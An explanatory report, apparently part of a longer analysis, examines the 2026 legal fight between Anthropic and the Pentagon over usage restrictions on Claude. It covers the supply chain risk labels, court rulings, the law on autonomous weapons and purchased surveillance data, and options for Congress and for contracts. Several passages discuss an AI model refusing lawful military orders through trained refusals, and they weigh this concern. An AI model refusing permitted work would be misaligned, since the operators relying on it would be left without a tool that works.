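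### A commander needs a tool that works

The Pentagon also argues that officers need to know their equipment will carry out lawful orders. An officer defending a base against missiles may have a minute to act. She might reasonably prefer a weaker system that she understands to a better one that occasionally refuses orders for reasons nobody foresaw. Thayer argued that a supplier able to "withhold, alter, or condition access" creates this kind of risk even if it does not intend sabotage. The D.C. Circuit accepted a similar argument in September.

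The same court had already leaned this way in April, when it refused to suspend the label. In the order, which The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, the judges wrote that suspending it would mean "judicial management of how, and through whom" the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. They also objected to making the military keep "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services". These are good reasons for judges to stay out of wartime purchasing, but they do not show that the military needs every product to be available for every lawful use.

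In March, 149 former judges had told the court that "no one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic", KVIA reported. Lin took the same view in her March injunction, which expressly left the Pentagon free to move to other AI providers. The former judges were right about Anthropic's own contracts, but less clearly right about other companies' products that contain Claude, which the Pentagon might have kept receiving if the court had suspended the label.

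The commander's worry doesn't fit the two restrictions well. A contract term can't make software fail, and Anthropic has no means of disabling a deployed model, so an officer who ignored the usage policy would have breached the contract, but the model would have kept working. Vague wording was the more realistic danger. Suppose a ship's crew wants a model to shoot down incoming drones automatically. Because the drones carry no people, shooting them down might not count as "lethal" autonomous warfare, but an officer should not have to decide that during an attack. A list of permitted defensive systems in the contract would have solved much of the problem.

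Trained refusals are harder to plan for, but the Pentagon's conduct suggests it found Claude dependable enough. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the contract talks collapsed. It may have had no replacement ready, though. Michael said that by 20 November the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities".

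Some former military and intelligence leaders sided with Anthropic. Twenty-two former senior military officials, including former secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force and a former head of the Coast Guard, asked the California court to block the label, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Microsoft and retired military chiefs back AI company Anthropic in court fight*. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, signed a separate letter that called the label "a profound departure from its intended purpose", Gizmodo reported. In October Leon Panetta, a former head of both the CIA and the Pentagon, urged the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. He and other supporters claimed that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI, according to Foretek (2026).

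These officials know what commanders need, and their support makes it harder to call Anthropic's position naive about war. But they mostly criticized the label. An officer can think the label was an abuse of power and still refuse to use a restricted model in battle.

### The phone call and the executive's question

The government offered two incidents as evidence that Anthropic wanted control over operations. One was a discussion on 4 December about calling the company in real time for an exception to a red line. Michael described this to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California as a demand for an approval role.

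Even on Michael's account, the Pentagon would have needed to call only about uses its contract already forbade, not about ordinary operations. Without the possibility of an exception, those uses would always have been forbidden.

However, the offer exposes a weakness in Anthropic's position. An officer under attack has no time to call a supplier. A company that grants exceptions during a crisis also comes close to judging particular operations, even if it can only loosen the rules. Exceptions agreed in advance would have been more consistent with Amodei's public claim that Anthropic had never tried to limit the use of its technology case by case.

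Official descriptions of the other incident, the executive's question about Claude's use in the overseas operation, vary a good deal. Michael wrote in his memorandum that Anthropic's leadership had questioned a use "clearly permitted" under the existing terms, but he later traced this to one executive's comment to a software vendor. In its April order, the D.C. Circuit described a disagreement between Anthropic and the Pentagon about permitted uses. By September, in Anthropic v. Department of War, Katsas was describing a dispute "over whether the contractual prohibitions barred the use of Claude" in the operation.

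If the use was clearly permitted, as Michael wrote, it is hard to see what the contractual dispute was about. The facts Lin set out do not establish what the executive asked or why, though the D.C. Circuit had its own record, which may contain more. A supplier that asks whether its model can do a dangerous job well is being careful, but one that hints it might object to the mission gives the customer reason to worry. The incident is poor evidence that Anthropic would have interfered, but it gave the Pentagon good reason to ask where the company stood. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

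### One exception might invite others

A modern weapon contains parts and software from many suppliers. If the developer of the AI model may forbid autonomous strikes, then the company that supplies the maps may forbid operations in cities, and the maker of the radio may forbid wars that Congress has not declared. The military could then use the weapon only for missions that every supplier allowed. If ten suppliers each independently ruled out a random 5 percent of lawful missions, the weapon would be available for only about 60 percent of them. Only the Pentagon would be responsible for that result, even though no one had chosen it.

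Michael made a version of this argument on CNBC in November. He said the Pentagon's supply chain consists largely of weapons developers, so a model that neither he nor they can use for weapons work is "a risk to our supply chain". He was describing broader restrictions than the two in the court record, but the same reasoning applies to any restriction on military use.

The calculation assumes that many suppliers want exceptions, and there is little sign of that. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that his other vendors had "never raised" its concerns. His January memorandum had also already made the any-lawful-use clause a standard term. A buyer that requires the same clause of every supplier can prevent exceptions from spreading without labelling anyone a security risk.

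The argument for overruling developers would be stronger if the few companies that make the most capable models all kept the same restriction, because the Pentagon could not buy a comparable model without it. But if competing companies independently concluded that their models should not fire weapons unsupervised, a sensible buyer would want to know why before overruling them.

### What the law requires of autonomous weapons

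All three arguments for government control depend on the assumption that the law already prohibits the worst uses. If it does, a supplier's additional limits achieve little.

The laws of war apply to AI weapons as they do to any others. Attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, take feasible precautions, and avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage they expect. None of these rules requires a person to approve each strike, and no general American statute does either. The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy that OpenAI's contract cites. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and, as far as the public record clearly shows, last reissued it on 25 January 2023.

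The 2023 directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment, which depend on the weapon and the situation. A commander can arguably exercise that judgment by deciding when and where to switch the weapon on.

Autonomous weapons must also pass realistic tests and, with some exceptions, two reviews by senior officials. The first review comes before formal development and the second before the military fields the weapon. The under secretary for research and engineering, currently Michael, is one of the three officials who must approve development. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

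| Weapon | 2023 directive | Anthropic's restriction |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on a target an operator chose | Semi-autonomous; generally no senior review | Probably allows it |
| A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while the crew supervises | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review | Unclear |
| A drone that searches an area and attacks the vehicles it judges hostile | Autonomous; two senior reviews unless waived | Forbids it |

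Real systems don't always fit these categories. If an operator marks a square kilometre and tells a drone to attack the tanks inside it, people could disagree about whether the operator or the drone selected the targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap. Anthropic's phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" also lacks an agreed meaning.

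The policy may also be changing. In June President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report. That deadline fell in early September, and it isn't clear whether the Pentagon has published an update. In its revised targeting doctrine, the Pentagon anticipates systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in December on plans for a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

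A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, and that a person is "always in the loop" for critical operational decisions. Both statements may be accurate today, but an any-lawful-use clause also covers whatever the Pentagon later allows itself to do. The Pentagon writes the most specific rule on autonomous weapons, interprets it and can waive parts of it, so "lawful" is a weak limit on those weapons. The rule still has some value, because testing and senior review could stop a bad weapon, and an official who waived them would have to justify that if the weapon killed the wrong people.

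### What the law allows with bought data

Surveillance law distinguishes data the government forces someone to hand over from data it buys. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past movements from a phone company, even though the company already holds the records. The case concerned compelled disclosure, and intelligence agencies have taken the view that it does not require a warrant for data anyone can buy.

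The statutes leave a similar gap. The Stored Communications Act stops phone and internet companies from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, but it generally lets them share those records with private buyers. A data broker can then sell the information to an agency that would otherwise have needed a court order. The Pentagon's intelligence manual counts information that the public can buy as "publicly available", which makes it easier to collect.

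The Pentagon already uses this freedom. The brief attached to ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) describes several purchases, often citing the agencies' own letters and memoranda. The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in 2021 that it had been buying location data from smartphones inside the United States for two and a half years, and that its analysts needed only internal approval to search it. US Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, a tool that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it and follow one of them elsewhere. Other military customers got location data that came from a weather app and popular Muslim prayer and dating apps.

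Five parts of the Pentagon, including the National Security Agency, have also bought access to internet traffic records that can reveal which websites people visit. Advisers to the director of national intelligence wrote in 2022 that commercial data "can be misused to pry into private lives". The ACLU and CDT are campaigning organisations that supported Anthropic, but their evidence on these purchases comes largely from the government.

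The law does impose some limits. The Privacy Act restricts records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, and the intelligence manual requires an authorised purpose for collecting information about them. The Defense Intelligence Agency said in its 2021 memorandum that it had permitted searches of its American location data only five times. This restraint comes from internal rules and from the analyst time that searches require.

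AI reduces the work needed to identify and profile people from location data. These datasets often label each phone with a code instead of its owner's name. An analyst can usually work out who owns a phone from where it is at night and during the working day, then look up that person's posts and browsing. Doing this for one suspect is routine detective work. A language model connected to the right databases could do it for everyone who attended a protest, and the ACLU and CDT argue that it could finish in moments what once took dozens of analysts weeks or months.

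The Pentagon's spokesman called mass surveillance of Americans illegal, and some kinds are, such as tapping the nation's phones without court approval. But there is no general ban on buying and analysing data about millions of Americans, so Anthropic was right that its restriction would have forbidden things the law may allow. The government can answer that Congress should close any gap in the law, rather than a software company through a contract. Congress is better suited to do that, but a seller doesn't need a statute to decline to take part in something. Until Congress acts, a limit to "lawful" uses gives Americans little protection against this kind of analysis.

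### Are the models reliable enough?

Anthropic based its technical objections on its own training and testing of Claude up to early 2026. Its conclusions are those of a party to the lawsuit, and Lin reported them without error rates. But she treated it as undisputed that language models can produce answers their makers never intended, and that the risk grows when a model acts with little or no human supervision. Newer models may do better, but general improvement would not show that a model can tell a soldier from a farmer carrying a shovel.

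The Pentagon's public statements don't contradict Anthropic on this point. The targeting doctrine warns that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in June that a new network of AI agents would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". Neither he nor the doctrine claims that current models are ready to choose targets alone.

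Proving that models were ready would take a great deal of testing. If a model makes no mistakes in *n* independent and realistic trials, evaluators can be 95 percent confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it wrongly attacks less than once in 10,000 trials, they would need around 30,000 trials without a mistake. An enemy can also create situations that the tests did not cover, for example by disguising vehicles. The same arithmetic applies if a commander wants to know that a model will almost never refuse a lawful order.

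The main difficulty with surveillance is that the people an agency wants to find are rare. An excellent model searching the records of 250 million adults for 1,000 people planning attacks might catch 99 percent of them and wrongly flag only 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would still flag about 250,000 innocent people along with 990 plotters, so only about one flagged person in 250 would be a plotter. The agency would then have to investigate everyone flagged or trust the model's ranking.

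Human review helps only if reviewers have time to disagree. The ACLU and CDT cite a *Washington Post* investigation that found police ignoring their own standards after a facial recognition match. Military officers choosing targets face more time pressure than detectives, and the Pentagon expects AI to "increase the tempo of operations".

There is little public evidence about how AI performs in combat. The Pentagon is investigating a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab that killed an estimated 120 children, but Bloomberg's report doesn't say that AI chose the target, so the strike can't yet count as evidence about the models. The Pentagon knows far more than the public about how AI has performed in its operations. If AI has performed well, publishing even a summary of its error rates would do more to answer Anthropic's safety objection than the security label has.

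## Which institutions could settle the question?

As of 4 December 2026, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts, but a court order stops federal agencies from carrying out the wider bans that President Trump and Hegseth announced in February. Either position could still change, because Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case and Congress could rewrite both statutes.

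### What is in force now

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued the order against the wider bans. She entered final judgment on 27 August and granted relief in a separate order, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). She vacated (cancelled) the Section 3252 label and permanently barred agencies from enforcing the February directives. She considered the injunction necessary because cancelling the label would not have stopped an agency from reviving Trump's ban.

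The government asked Judge Lin to send the label back to the Pentagon for correction and leave it in force in the meantime, as the D.C. Circuit had done with the Pentagon's listing of Hesai. Lin refused because Hesai had won only on procedure, while Anthropic had also shown that its label broke the statute. She also refused to pause her ruling for seven days, since the government had obeyed her preliminary injunction for more than five months without identifying any harm. Agencies can still end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

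Lin had no power over the Section 4713 label because only the D.C. Circuit may review it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises defence contractors to treat the label as an active requirement and to look for indirect uses of Claude before certifying anything to a customer.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling is not quite final. When a losing party asks for rehearing in time, an appeals court withholds its mandate, the document that formally puts its judgment into effect. The government does not need the mandate to keep applying the label, because the ruling only rejected Anthropic's challenge and the court had already refused in April to suspend the label. The label therefore remains in effect during the hold, as it has since March.

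Pentagon officials have said little about the label they lost. Shortly after Lin's ruling, Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. By then the designation stood only under Section 4713.

The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed on 1 September. A spokesperson has since said that the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. Michael was more guarded on CNBC on 20 November. Asked whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he ruled out war activities, supply chain activities and "those things that they refuse to do", as Freedom Bunker quotes him. His answer does not exclude other work, such as finding software flaws with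 Mythos, which he had described in May as "a separate national security moment".

### Anthropic's petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or en banc, meaning before all the court's active judges. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) sets out the company's four arguments.

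The first issue concerns the word "manipulate". Anthropic argues that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility. In its petition, quoted by The Vanguard USA, it says the judges "transformed a statute aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that covers nearly every contractor.

Anthropic's second argument is that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. He invoked urgency "in a single conclusory sentence", the company says, and the majority excused this as harmless because a hearing "would not have affected" his decision. If courts readily accept that reasoning, the right to respond gives little protection, because an official who skips a hearing has usually made up his mind.

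Anthropic's third argument is constitutional. The company says that the panel departed from D.C. Circuit precedents on prior notice and gave an American company less protection than "purported foreign terrorist organizations". In earlier cases, the court had required notice for such groups. Finally, the company argues that the majority overlooked evidence of retaliation in Hegseth's statements, including his attacks on Anthropic's "ideology" and "defective altruism".

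Full courts mostly rehear cases to keep their precedents consistent or because a question is exceptionally important. Anthropic's constitutional argument about notice fits the first reason, since the court had decided Hesai's case only five weeks before it ruled on Anthropic's. The argument about "manipulate" fits the second. The retaliation argument is probably the weakest ground for rehearing, because the full court would have to reweigh evidence about one official's motive.

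On 18 November, the government opposed rehearing, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions, Foretek reported. That argument is hard to reconcile with the definition the government won, which covers most technology suppliers. It is easier to defend if it means that agencies have rarely used the power.

The filing is a mildly good sign for Anthropic. Under the federal appellate rules, a party may respond to a rehearing petition only if the court requests a response, and courts seldom grant a petition without requesting one. Nobody had reported a decision by 4 December.

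### Will the full court take the case?

In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Lawfare, 2026), Morse predicts that the D.C. Circuit will probably rehear Anthropic’s case. He bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had sided with the executive branch.

The full D.C. Circuit has overturned its own panels before. In August 2020, it overturned a panel that had blocked a House committee from suing to enforce a subpoena against Don McGahn, a former White House counsel. The same month, it overturned another panel that had ordered a judge to dismiss the criminal case against Michael Flynn, Trump's former national security adviser, as the Justice Department wanted. In *Harris v. Bessent* (2025), it voted 7–4 to undo a panel order that had let Trump remove members of two independent federal boards.

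Rehearing requires a majority of the active judges, or six votes when all eleven seats are filled. The seven judges who prevailed in 2025 could grant Anthropic's petition on their own. Anthropic may also have the vote of Henderson, who was on the losing side in 2025 but wrote the dissent in the company's favour this September.

There are reasons to be less confident than Morse. Three cases are a small sample, and he picked ones in which the court had acted. Like other appeals courts, the D.C. Circuit turns down nearly all rehearing petitions. *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case* (Lotshaw, 2026) reported on 2 December that the court had declined to rehear a case, leaving in place a ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportations. That refusal is an imperfect comparison because four of the judges said new government disclosures had made the facts behind the ruling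 out of date.

The full court's 2025 ruling also didn't last, because the Supreme Court suspended the board members' reinstatement that May, according to Law & Crime. Judges who expect the same to happen again may see little point in rehearing Anthropic's case. Some of the seven may also be more willing to defer to the executive on military purchasing than on who sits on a labour board. Anthropic's chances look much better than an ordinary petitioner's, but closer to even than Morse suggests.

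### What each ruling would decide

If the full court grants the petition, it will ordinarily set aside the panel's judgment. The label would still apply until the judges suspended it or struck it down, which could take many months. The grounds for the eventual decision would determine how much of the question it settled.

| Outcome | What it would settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
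| The D.C. Circuit refuses rehearing | Section 4713 covers a supplier that openly trains limits into its product | Whether a contract restriction is enough without any trained refusals |
| The full court adopts Henderson's reading | The label is void, and the power covers only subversive or deceptive acts | Whether Hegseth punished Anthropic for its speech |
| The full court rules only on notice | The Pentagon must hear from a supplier first unless it shows specific urgency | Whether the Pentagon may issue the same label after a hearing |
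| The full court finds retaliation | This label is void | Whether an agency that ignored a developer's speech could label it for the same restrictions |
| The Ninth Circuit reviews Lin's judgment | Whether the February directives and the Section 3252 label were lawful | The Section 4713 label |

A ruling on notice alone could leave Anthropic little better off. The court might return the decision to the Pentagon without cancelling the label, as it did for Hesai, and Hegseth could then hear the company out and reach the same conclusion. But he would have to explain it more fully in writing, which would give judges more to examine.

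The Ninth Circuit is a less likely place for a decision. The government appealed Lin's March injunction there (No. 26-2011), but that appeal is on hold, and her final judgment has largely made it moot. To contest the judgment, the government had to file a new appeal within 60 days, by 26 October. National Law Review wrote after the D.C. Circuit's decision that there had been no further action in California, and it isn't clear whether the government met the deadline. If it didn't, Lin's judgment will probably stand, though other courts would not have to follow her reasoning.

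If the appeals court refused to rehear the case, Anthropic would have 90 days from that refusal to ask the Supreme Court to hear it. The justices often choose cases to resolve disagreements between appeals courts. No such disagreement can develop over Section 4713, because Congress sent every challenge to one court, so at least four justices would have to think the question important enough to decide without one.

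None of these cases concerns an order under the Defense Production Act, so even a broad Supreme Court ruling on the label would not settle whether the government could make a developer retrain a model.

### What Congress could change

Congress could resolve more of the dispute than any court, because it can change the security labels and the law on weapons and surveillance. It has made little visible progress. The clearest vote on the dispute came in March, when a House committee rejected an amendment by Rep. Sam Liccardo that would have protected companies from blacklisting. A Senate bill that The Vanguard USA mentions would require large Pentagon AI suppliers to report incidents. Those reports might provide better evidence about how models behave, but the bill would not limit the labels.

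Congress's most promising way to settle the question is the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy law it has passed every year for more than six decades. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version for 2027. The two chambers have to agree on one text, and negotiators often add or drop provisions at that stage. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreement between lawmakers and the Pentagon, which may make Congress more willing to attach conditions. The Defense Production Act expires on 11 December unless Congress extends it again, which gives Congress another opportunity to address the question.

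Congress could narrow the supply chain risk label in Section 4713, but the effect would depend heavily on the wording. A sentence saying that a supplier's refusal of a contract term is not a supply chain risk would not have protected Anthropic, because the D.C. Circuit relied on the refusals trained into Claude. To reverse the ruling, Congress would have to change the definition itself, for instance by covering only manipulation that the supplier hides from the agency.

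Like Henderson's reading, that test would not cover a supplier that openly announced a shut-off in its radar. Congress could deal with that case separately by letting the Pentagon, after a hearing, exclude a product from a particular weapon because of a disclosed limit. The Pentagon would not have to find that the supplier endangers national security, so the supplier would avoid a label that frightens its other customers.

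Congress could go further by restricting the government's own surveillance. If a statute required a court order before the Pentagon could search purchased location data for an American's movements, a contract clause allowing any lawful use would exclude searches without one. Anthropic would then have much less reason to insist on its own surveillance restriction, and the Pentagon would lose little by accepting one. The law would also bind the Pentagon when it used a rival's model or no AI at all, so a developer could not win business by permitting such searches.

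Legislation would also address the complaint about accountability, because elected representatives would have set the limit. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation makes this case in Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*. His organisation supported Anthropic in court, but he objects to people's privacy depending on "closed-door contract negotiations" and the "whims of private companies", and he blames Congress for leaving the gap in the law.

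Congress has come fairly close to filling part of this gap. In April 2024 the House voted 219–199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying many records that they would otherwise need legal process to obtain. Rep. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, sponsored the bill, and Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Rand Paul, a Republican, had backed the idea. The Senate never voted on the bill, and it lapsed at the end of that Congress. It would have covered the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency, but probably not US Special Operations Command, which had also bought location data. A bill meant to replace Anthropic's restriction would have to cover the whole Pentagon.

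Limits on autonomous weapons are harder to write into law, because some defensive weapons have to fire faster than a person can decide. Congress has addressed the most extreme case, nuclear weapons. In the defence act for 2025, it declared a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use them. A similar rule for every lethal strike would roughly match Anthropic's restriction, though it would need an exception for ships' missile defences.

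Congress could pass a milder bill that writes the Pentagon's existing directive on autonomous weapons into law. The defense secretary could then no longer change the rules alone, and Congress could also remove the power to waive senior reviews. But the directive permits weapons that choose their own targets, so a developer that objected to supplying its model for them would still want its own restriction on that use.

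Congress could instead write into law Hegseth's requirement that contracts allow any lawful use. A later secretary could not then drop the requirement by issuing a new memorandum. Developers could still refuse to sell, and unless Congress addressed that too, the law would not settle whether the Pentagon may give a company a security label for refusing.

A law limiting use would still leave suppliers some reasons to set their own restrictions. A use can be lawful but beyond what a model can do, which was half of Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons. Government lawyers would interpret the new law, often in secret, and a president might argue that it interfered with his powers as commander in chief. A supplier that distrusted those lawyers might still want a restriction in the contract. But the remaining disagreement would mostly be about whether a product works, and buyers and sellers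 have practical ways to handle that.

### Who can check the Pentagon outside court?

Several officials can examine a label without waiting for a lawsuit, but most of them can only expose a problem.

| Check | Who can start it | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to congressional committees | The secretary must send it when he uses either label | Nothing by itself, though Congress can respond by withholding money or changing the law |
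| Inspector general's investigation | The inspector general, sometimes after a complaint or a request from Congress | Nothing directly; the findings may persuade the secretary or a court |
| Government Accountability Office audit | Usually a congressional committee | Nothing directly; the office makes recommendations |
| Bid protest | A company that has bid, or could bid, for the contract | It can delay an award, but cannot undo a Section 4713 label |

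The notice to committees could help Congress scrutinize exclusions. Under both statutes, the secretary has to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why he rejected them. Lin found that Hegseth's letters under Section 3252 described none. A committee could have asked about this omission in March, five months before she ruled. Section 4713 also requires agency heads to review each exclusion every year, so Hegseth should review Anthropic's by March 2027, and a committee could ask what he had reconsidered.

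Congress can track the rules on autonomous weapons in a similar way. The defence act for 2024 requires the secretary of defence to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the Pentagon's directive on these weapons. Lawmakers may therefore learn of a change before the public does.

The Pentagon's inspector general could investigate whether officials feared sabotage or wanted to punish or pressure the company, a question on which the courts disagreed. The office can demand internal documents that neither court saw. But the secretary has authority over investigations that touch operational plans or intelligence, and he can halt them if he finds it necessary for national security. The inspector general would then have to report the halt to Congress. Trump dismissed the previous permanent inspector general in January 2025, which may make a successor more cautious about embarrassing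 the administration.

Auditors have already found weak oversight of AI inside the Pentagon. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, reported in October that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council had no charter and had not met between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials had filled only three of ten authorised posts for responsible AI work by February 2026, according to Bot Mutiny. During this period the Pentagon expanded its use of AI and then fell out with Anthropic, so suppliers had some reason to doubt that anyone inside was monitoring that use closely.

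Bid protests are the usual remedy for a company that thinks a contract competition was unfair. GAO hears many of them and normally decides within 100 days, during which the agency usually has to pause the procurement. A developer could protest against an any-lawful-use clause before bids were due, arguing that it restricted competition more than the Pentagon's needs justified. The developer would probably lose, because GAO gives the military wide latitude to decide what it needs.

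Many AI suppliers could not get a bid protest heard. A developer whose model reaches the Pentagon through a company like Palantir is often not a bidder, so it cannot protest. GAO also generally declines to review awards of "other transaction" agreements, a flexible form of contract that the Pentagon used for its 2025 deals with AI developers. And a protest cannot challenge a Section 4713 label, because only the D.C. Circuit may review one.

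### Contracts that would leave less to fight over

The Pentagon and its suppliers could avoid much of the conflict without involving the courts or Congress by specifying in their contracts what a model must do and what happens if the parties disagree.

Acceptance testing would deal with trained refusals. The parties would list the tasks the model had to perform, and the Pentagon would test each new version on them before accepting it. Suppose the contract allowed at most one refusal per 1,000 permitted tasks, and evaluators wanted 95 percent confidence that a model met that limit. To pass, the model could refuse at most four tasks in 10,000 independent and realistic trials. If a new version failed, the Pentagon could reject it and keep running the old one while the developer decided whether to fix it.

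The Pentagon already tests models, so the main change would be to agree on the pass mark. The parties would then argue about a measured refusal rate instead of whether the Pentagon trusts a company. Testing would not catch every rare situation. It also would not help if the developer objected to a task on the list, but the parties would discover that disagreement before they signed.

Buying from several suppliers reduces the harm when one of them refuses a contract term. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with xAI, Google and six other technology companies to use their AI on classified systems. Having eight suppliers helps much less if engineers have built each military product around a single model. A contract could require the builder to show that the product also works with a second model, though testing both would cost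 more at the start.

A handover clause would cover cases where the parties can't agree and the military still depends on the product. Either side could give notice. The developer would then keep supplying the existing model on the existing terms for a fixed period and help the Pentagon install a replacement at the Pentagon's expense. Nine months or a year might be sensible, since some contractors expected to need at least six months just to develop a substitute for Claude.

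Amodei had repeatedly offered this kind of help, but a binding clause would have been more useful to the Pentagon, which could have enforced it even if relations soured. The clause would also need to bind the firms that build Claude into military products, since Hegseth justified his "clean break" partly by the difficulty of finding and reviewing every such system. Those firms could list where they use the model and apply the same handover terms to their own suppliers.

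Such a clause could not rule out a security label, because a contracting officer has no authority to sign away a power that Congress gave the secretary. But the secretary would have to explain why an orderly handover his own department had negotiated was not a less intrusive measure.
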